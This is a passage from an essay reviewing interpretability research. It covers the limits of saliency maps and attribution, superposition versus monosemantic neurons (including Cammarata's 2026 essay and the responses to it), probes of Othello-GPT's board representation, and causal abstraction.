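Yona and Greenfeld show this with example maps, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. They don't show that its maps of ordinary photographs are informative. If the map of a bird looks the same before and after training, that map is still no evidence of what the network learned about birds.

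Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that uninformative noise gets nearly the best possible SSIM score, which favours plain gradients because these are noisy in deep networks. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If no lower layer responds to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can either, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals after a layer was randomised, so the maps should have remained similar too.

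Binder and colleagues then covered the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 images with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did better on this measure than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking. They concede that blurred patches make images unnatural, so neither ranking is decisive. Their point about intact lower layers also does not apply at the end of the cascade, because every layer is random by then, and guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same. They recommend keeping the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect.

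### A theorem about guessing

Even a method that responds to the weights may not answer the questions people have. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing at such questions.

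Suppose income is the only feature, the baseline is 0 and an applicant's income is 1. Model A's score equals income. Model B's score rises at a rate of 4 until income reaches 0.5, then falls at a rate of 2. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's income, so any complete method must give income an attribution of 1 in both. But if income rises to 1.1, A's score rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8. The attribution therefore cannot show whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

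The general theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients qualify, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others.
- The question concerns a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline includes values outside it.
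- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and bend freely outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.
- The user sees only the attribution and knows nothing else that would narrow down the model.

Under these conditions, the worst-case success rates for recognising two kinds of model (say, rising and falling) add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin achieves the same total, with 0.5 for each kind. So does always answering "rising", with 1 for rising models and 0 for falling ones.

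Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. They do correctly show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for model A and −2 for model B.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks cause the same trouble, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the questions were about single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of a map.

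Their alternative is to run the model many times with altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which the model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. This takes a lot of computation, but it measures what the user wants to know.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still develop attribution methods, now often for language models, where the inputs are tokens instead of pixels. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks both input tokens and internal components of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its tests check whether deleting the top-ranked tokens makes the model's answer less probable, and whether the answer stays as probable when all the other tokens are deleted instead.

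Such tests have their own problems. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method can score better because the test leaves more of the text in place. If tokens survive in proportion to their importance scores, a method that rates every token highly preserves most of the prompt, and therefore the answer. The paper therefore makes every method retain the same expected amount of information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that gradients describe smaller changes than people usually care about, while deletion gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. It defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated margin of error, and treats masking a token as a fair intervention only if the model saw masked text during training.

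In another impossibility result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If two features are nearly identical, one accurate model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change between them. Software has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the logic is sound but doesn't show how often the assumptions hold.

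Researchers still use randomisation as a check, and sometimes conclude too much when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision model, finds that its maps change a great deal and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the change shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) call comparison with a random network "a very low bar", though some findings from probes and sparse autoencoders also have trouble clearing it.

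### The claim that was abandoned

Researchers no longer claim that a saliency map shows what a network bases its decision on if it highlights what a person would look at. Critics of the randomisation test do not defend that claim. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that are independent of it, and Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation. For complete and linear methods, a large attribution does not in general predict what happens when a feature changes, although people still use these methods to make such predictions.

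Saliency methods are still sound for narrower purposes. A gradient correctly gives how the network's output responds to a very small change in the input, integrated gradients correctly divide the difference in score between an image and a chosen baseline among the pixels, and a map can help to find an object in a photograph. The mathematics was never in dispute, and it does not describe the steps inside the network between the pixels and the score. That weakens the case a selective realist could make that the sound part of the theory survived.

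## The cat-and-car neuron: three explanations from 2020 to 2026

To describe the steps that saliency maps leave out, researchers needed a unit of description, and the neuron was the obvious candidate. Using single neurons as units works well for the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, but neuron 4e:55, deeper in the same network, became the standard example of a case where it doesn't.

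In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later used 4e:55 to show how far real neurons are from the simple "dog" detector people might hope for.

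Polysemanticity makes circuits hard to read. If 4e:55 excites a later neuron, the connection might be about cats or about cars. If ten active neurons each have two possible meanings, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to read them together.

### Superposition

Most of the field explained the neuron with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more if the angles only have to be close to 90°. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too.

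Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out whether they would accept that price. Each input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions, so each output begins as the feature's own value plus any leakage from the others. The bias b can subtract a constant, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which removes small leaks. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

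Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are active most of the time. When features are rarely active, it starts to store extra ones, first as pairs of opposite directions and then in other arrangements.

For example, five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart in a plane, can represent five features in two dimensions. The dot product of two neighbouring arrows is cos 72°, or 0.309, and that of two arrows 144° apart is cos 144°, or −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the leak between neighbours.

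| Features active, each with value 1 | Output for each active feature | Output for the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 0 |
| Two neighbours, 72° apart | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 | 0 |
| Two that are 144° apart | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so 0 | 0.309 for the one between them, 0 for the rest |
| All five | 0 − 0.309 = −0.309, so 0 | none left |

When a single feature is active, the network recovers it at about 70% of its true strength and outputs no other features. When two features 144° apart are active, the network loses both and outputs an inactive one instead. When all five are active, their arrows cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

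Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the others, and that all five matter equally. The obvious alternative is to reserve the two dimensions for two of the features, restore those perfectly and always output the average value for the other three. The average total squared error of the two arrangements is:

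| Chance that each feature is active | Five features at 72° | Two features kept, three guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.143 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 0.75 |

When each feature appears in 5% of inputs, any given pair appears together in only one input in 400, so collisions rarely cause errors and the network constantly benefits from the three extra features. At 50%, collisions are normal, and the network would do better to drop three features.

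On this account, "cat face" and "car front" each have their own direction in the layer that contains 4e:55, and both directions point partly along that neuron's axis. Later layers can still distinguish cats from cars using other neurons. The pairing is arbitrary. Cat faces could just as well have shared the neuron with violins, provided the two rarely appeared together, so researchers would learn almost nothing from studying which features share a neuron. They would have to recover the directions from the whole layer at once, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

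The toy models show that superposition can happen and when it is useful, but they cannot show that it happened in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues invented the features and made them independent, so the network had no similarities to exploit and could store more features only by packing unrelated ones together. Cats, dogs and cars, by contrast, have things in common that a network could exploit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

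Despite that caution, polysemanticity became the field's normal starting point. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described it as widespread in language models. The paper used several cooperating AI agents to describe neurons, because existing methods made a single pass and missed some of a neuron's meanings.

### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew the example on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He had looked hundreds of times at the images that excite 4e:55. This time he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show, and concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". The blogger thezvi reproduces the passage in *I Can See Everything*.

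A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are the best evidence for the new reading, because nobody who thought 4e:55 detected cats and cars would have predicted a response to pool tables. It is less clear how a V shape explains the neuron's response to cat legs.

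Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than the original. If the neuron responds to V shapes in general, cats and cars are just two of the things that activate it. But a neuron could also have learned cat faces and car fronts separately, in which case their resemblance explains only why the same neuron detects both.

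Cammarata calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis", and it has not been peer reviewed. He works for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Goodfire benefits if people believe networks are legible. On the other hand, Cammarata is arguing against his own best-known work, which researchers don't do lightly.

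### How unrelated things could end up together

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with an explanation he calls recursive generalization. On this account, a neuron learns to detect one pattern early in training, then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. One of his examples is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it mixes unrelated things.

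Another example is a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and cigarette-wrapping machines, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show how a hidden theme can make sense of a jumble, but it also shows how easily a clever person can find a theme in almost any jumble, especially if a chain of loose associations counts as one. The "pr" neuron is more convincing than the V shape because decoding an address gives a definite answer, which could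 have contradicted the explanation. Watching a neuron during training is a better test still, because its responses could appear in an order that doesn't fit the proposed chain. Cammarata says that he has now done this and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that later designers had found help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. If polysemanticity came from a shortage of neurons, this should not have worked, because the new network had no more neurons and just as much to learn. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single car neuron where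 a larger network has several for different kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

This is the strongest part of the case, though it would be stronger if the people judging the neurons did not know which network each came from. It is also mostly evidence about other networks, and a tidy retrained version does not prove that the messy original was tidy underneath. Cammarata answers that he also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had spread to adjacent concepts.

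*Zoom In* had presented further evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found it in 2019 and assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. If no later neuron uses it, the circuit is not evidence of storage, because storing a feature serves no purpose unless it is retrieved.

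### Counting neurons with one job

The most widely repeated figures from the essay concern language models. In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of some text, and the team scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% "by our most generous measure". Results at Anthropic were no better. When researchers there rated neurons in a small one-layer model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

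In 2026 Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. According to Hindustan Times, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to change the figure much.

The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a written description predicted its activations well. A neuron could fail if GPT-4 described it badly, if GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description, or if its weaker activations followed no rule that fits in a sentence. The 2026 figure depends on whether a neuron has one main theme. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. It has one main meaning, but the description "the *Titanic*" would predict its weaker activations poorly. thezvi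 also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, which in models of this kind can include strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Because the two ends have opposite effects, it is reasonable to treat them separately, but this makes the count more lenient, since a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends counts as two poles with one job each.

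The count also depends on how weak an activation can be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata says so himself and asks readers to treat the figures as a rough guide. The pentagon of five features gives an idea of how much this can matter. If the arrow for feature 1 lies along the axis of the first of the two units, the activations are:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
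| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 |

This network stores five features in two dimensions, so it is in superposition by construction. But if we ignore every activation weaker than 0.6, three of its four poles appear to respond to exactly one feature. With a cut-off of 0.5, only one does, and with a cut-off of 0.3, none do. The example is artificial, and rotating the pentagon would change the counts. Even so, a high share of poles that respond mainly to one feature is weak evidence against superposition unless the weak activations turn out not to matter.

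In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion paper of 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks (7.8%) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. So most weak activations contribute little to ordinary predictions, although the 2.9% could still include the loss of a rare but important use.

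Those figures come from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous follow-up by inneratom-ai (2026), which measured how many neurons 23 other open models need if the same 2.9% rise in error is allowed. Within each of four model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has far more neurons in total. These results don't fully support the paper's title, since the number of neurons a model needs doesn't show whether each of them has one meaning. They do suggest that one favourable model made neurons look sparser than they usually are, and that explaining a single prediction gets harder as models grow.

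### What the critics said

Some readers were ecstatic about the essay, and one OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks its idea of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. If a neuron has three meanings that the network treats as similar, he would call it one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a strict count, but it makes the headline figure less exciting, because a person who has to monitor the neuron still needs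 to know all three meanings.

Nanda also worries that neurons might do things in combination that they don't do alone. In the example that Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them one by one, and a complete list of what each neuron does on its own would not show what any pair does. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations matter is an open question. He expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That seems plausible for finding labels, but it does less to address Nanda's point that no one can guarantee the explanation is complete.

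Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and said the news was not a full solution.

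Potts made his remark before the companion paper came out. "Hunch" is now too dismissive a word for the claims about language models, though it still fits the speculation that interpretability may soon become tractable. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. We can know that a neuron responds to V shapes and still know very little about how the network arrives at an answer, just as we can know every word in a language without knowing the argument of a particular book. In the terms used earlier, most of the audit concerns what is present in a neuron's activations, while Hilton is talking about the algorithm.

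### Telling the explanations apart

A neuron that detects V shapes and a neuron that combines separate features for cats and cars would both fire for cat faces and car fronts. We therefore can't tell which kind a neuron is by showing it more photographs of cats and cars, though other tests could distinguish them.

| Test | If the neuron packs two unrelated features | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
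| Show it V shapes that are neither cats nor cars | Little response | Strong response |
| Round off a cat's chin in an image but keep the eyes and fur | It still responds | It responds much less |
| Read the weights from earlier layers | Separate groups of cat parts and car parts | Edges that meet at a point, whatever the object |
| See what later neurons do with the signal | They combine it with other neurons to recover "cat" or "car" | They use the V itself |
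| Retrain from a different random start | Cats share a neuron with something else | Cats and cars end up together again |

The pool tables and bullet trains support the V shape on the first test. The re-examined car circuit is relevant to the fourth, although it involves different neurons. Since the revision of 30 October, the weights from earlier layers have been the most important evidence about 4e:55. If the neuron gets its input from whisker and headlight detectors, it has learned two things that happen to look alike.

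The result may well be mixed, with some weights that respond to any pointed shape and others that are specific to cats or cars. In that case, "one concept or two?" probably has no definite answer. *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the English word "gate". People whose language has separate words for gates for people and gates for vehicles might think that the English word has two meanings, but English speakers see one. Similarly, "V shapes" is a short description of what excites 4e:55 that has some exceptions, and a list of cat faces, car fronts, cat legs and pool-table corners is a longer description with fewer. On Dennett's view, both could be real patterns. According to the superposition explanation, however, the grouping is arbitrary and would come out differently if the network were trained again, and whether that is true does not depend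 on anyone's vocabulary.

Some researchers now study what a neuron does as well as what makes it fire. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata writes that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow", and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, take a similar approach. They look at what each neuron adds to a model's output and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two otherwise unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

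This is better evidence than a list of inputs that activate a neuron, because it includes interventions and comes from outside Goodfire, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It also changes the question, because the inputs to the "John" neuron are unrelated, as the 2020 definition of polysemanticity requires, but the same word comes next in each.

Language models would still have superposition even if nearly every neuron had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions, and they note that it can occur in vectors that have no neurons of their own, such as word embeddings. The residual stream is another such vector. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 dimensions, and all 307,200 neurons write to it. If 70% of them have one main meaning, that is about 215,000 neurons. Even if a hundred neurons shared each meaning, there would still be about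 2,150 meanings for 1,600 dimensions. The more neurons have a single meaning, the more meanings the residual stream has to carry, and later layers must have some way of telling them apart.

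## Probes for the board in a network that plays Othello

Researchers who use a probe choose a property and then check whether a network's activations contain information about it, whereas those who study a neuron have to guess what it might respond to. The result of a probe is easiest to judge when the correct answer is known for every input, as it is in a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, then used probes to look for the state of the board in its activations.

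In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence whose words are the 60 squares players can move to (the four centre squares start occupied). They trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they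 trained another model without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rates at the best layer.

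| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with two layers | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network do better than guessing because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred. But the nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one there, so it can't be computing the whole board by itself from whatever activations it receives. Training the network must have made the board much easier to read from its activations.

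To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then ran the rest of the network. They repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers can otherwise recover the old board from information the edit missed. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

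The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach. The network had not been trained on any games that lead to the second set of boards, yet its predictions for them followed the rules.

The fact that the edits were made in five layers complicates the idea that the board is stored in one place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. If so, one layer may be enough for reading the board but not for controlling it, although editing a single layer did have some effect.

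### From black and white to mine and yours

Because linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the labels. Using the same network, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black or white.

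Multiplication converts one set of labels into the other. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m·p, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (m) | Colour (m·p) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | Mine, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Black, +1 | Yours, −1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Mine, +1 | White, −1 |
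| White, −1 | Yours, −1 | Black, +1 |

No weighted sum of m and p can separate black discs from white ones. Both m and p average zero across the two black rows and across the two white rows, so any weighted sum of them has the same average for both colours. A nonlinear probe succeeded because it can multiply m by p.

This also accounts for the 75%. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76%.

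Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, such as the "mine" direction for a particular square. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is further evidence for the new labels. Those heads are part of the network, so their behaviour doesn't depend on how anyone labels a probe's training data.

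Li and colleagues correctly found that the board can be read from the network and that editing the network's representation of it changes the predicted moves, but they were wrong about how the network stores it. Their edits still worked because the player to move is fixed at any point in the game. If black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "yours" into "mine".

This is a better case for selective realism than the ether was. The editing experiments supported the claim that survived and did not require the representation to be nonlinear. The only evidence for nonlinearity was that linear probes had failed with one choice of labels. A careful reader in 2022 could have seen that the claim of nonlinearity had less support.

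### How the network works out the board

A person would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT would need about one layer per move to do this, but it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. It therefore has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Nanda and colleagues found some of the network's intermediate results, including directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted one of these directions, the predicted moves mostly changed as if the disc had not been flipped, with an average of 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

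*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to look for neurons that follow local rules. These rules can depend on who owns a square, whether its disc has just been flipped and whether someone has just played there. For example, a local rule might be that my disc on D4 becomes yours if you have just played C4 and already own E4. Enough such rules could produce an accurate board in nearly every game, even if no part of the network applied the general rule of capture. A probe would not show whether the network used local rules or the general one, because it reads only the resulting board.

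From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always seem to work out the board first. They suggest that it uses a shortcut late in the game, because few squares are empty and a growing share of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use the board as one of several ways to find the legal moves, and a description that mentions only the board would be incomplete.

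### Does the model have a coherent world model?

In this debate, a *world model* is an internal representation of whatever produces the data, which is the board in Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Their best reported accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision was 99%, and they found similar board features in the different models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. The results do make it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network.

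Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained models on Othello until their top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. They then briefly retrained the models on small data sets with randomly generated outputs and tested how they generalised to new inputs. If a model organises games by their boards, two move sequences that lead to the same board should get similar outputs, and sequences that lead to different boards should get less similar ones. The Othello models did not show this pattern.

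This result is compatible with the editing experiments. A network can use the board to find legal moves but rely on other features when trained on a new task. Different boards can also have the same legal moves, and training a model only to predict those moves does little to make it distinguish such boards. The result does count against the stronger idea that Othello-GPT understands games in terms of the board, as a player does, and so would use the board to learn anything new.

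### When the probe does the work

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises an old worry about the 2022 result, that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. The board depends only on the moves, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any activations that preserve the moves.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. It might have learned from its training examples that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the network had worked out about the sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the whole text with these tags and trains the same kind of probe again. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it appears. The network can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has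 to learn them itself. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the probe depends on what the network has computed, but if selectivity is low, this remains uncertain. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this interpretation. Its method, which obtains the tag by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method compared, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. It probably scored well on the random tags because they still depend on which word is present, and a network's activations contain that information. A high score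 on random tags therefore doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from what the probe itself learned.

Control tasks also have to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control.

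Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probe scores with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that simple inputs already allow, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible with the full input. The normalised score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, a transformer combined the results of several studies, and researchers used a probe to look for a quantity required for weighting them. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Rescaled between the floor and ceiling, the score was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the network was extracting about the same share of the available information. The raw scores alone could have suggested that it had stopped representing the quantity properly.

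Garg also retested four well-known claims based on probes, including the one about Othello. Some held up, while the input text alone largely explained others.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Since probes only detect information, many researchers prefer *causal abstraction*, which uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that causal abstraction faces the same problem.

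One of their tasks is to take four items and answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes v₁ (whether the first pair matches) and v₂ (whether the second does), then checks whether they are equal. Suppose that in one input only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If we replace v₁ with its value from another input, in which the first pair doesn't match, v₁ and v₂ are both false and the answer becomes "yes". If a network runs this algorithm, its answer should change in the same way when an experimenter makes the corresponding swap inside it.

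To make the swap, the experimenter has to find v₁ in the network. An *alignment map* is an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. Some entries stand for v₁, others for v₂, and the rest for neither. The experimenter applies φ to the activations from both inputs, copies the v₁ entries from one list to the other, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually find φ by training it to make these answers agree, then measure the accuracy on swaps they didn't use for training.

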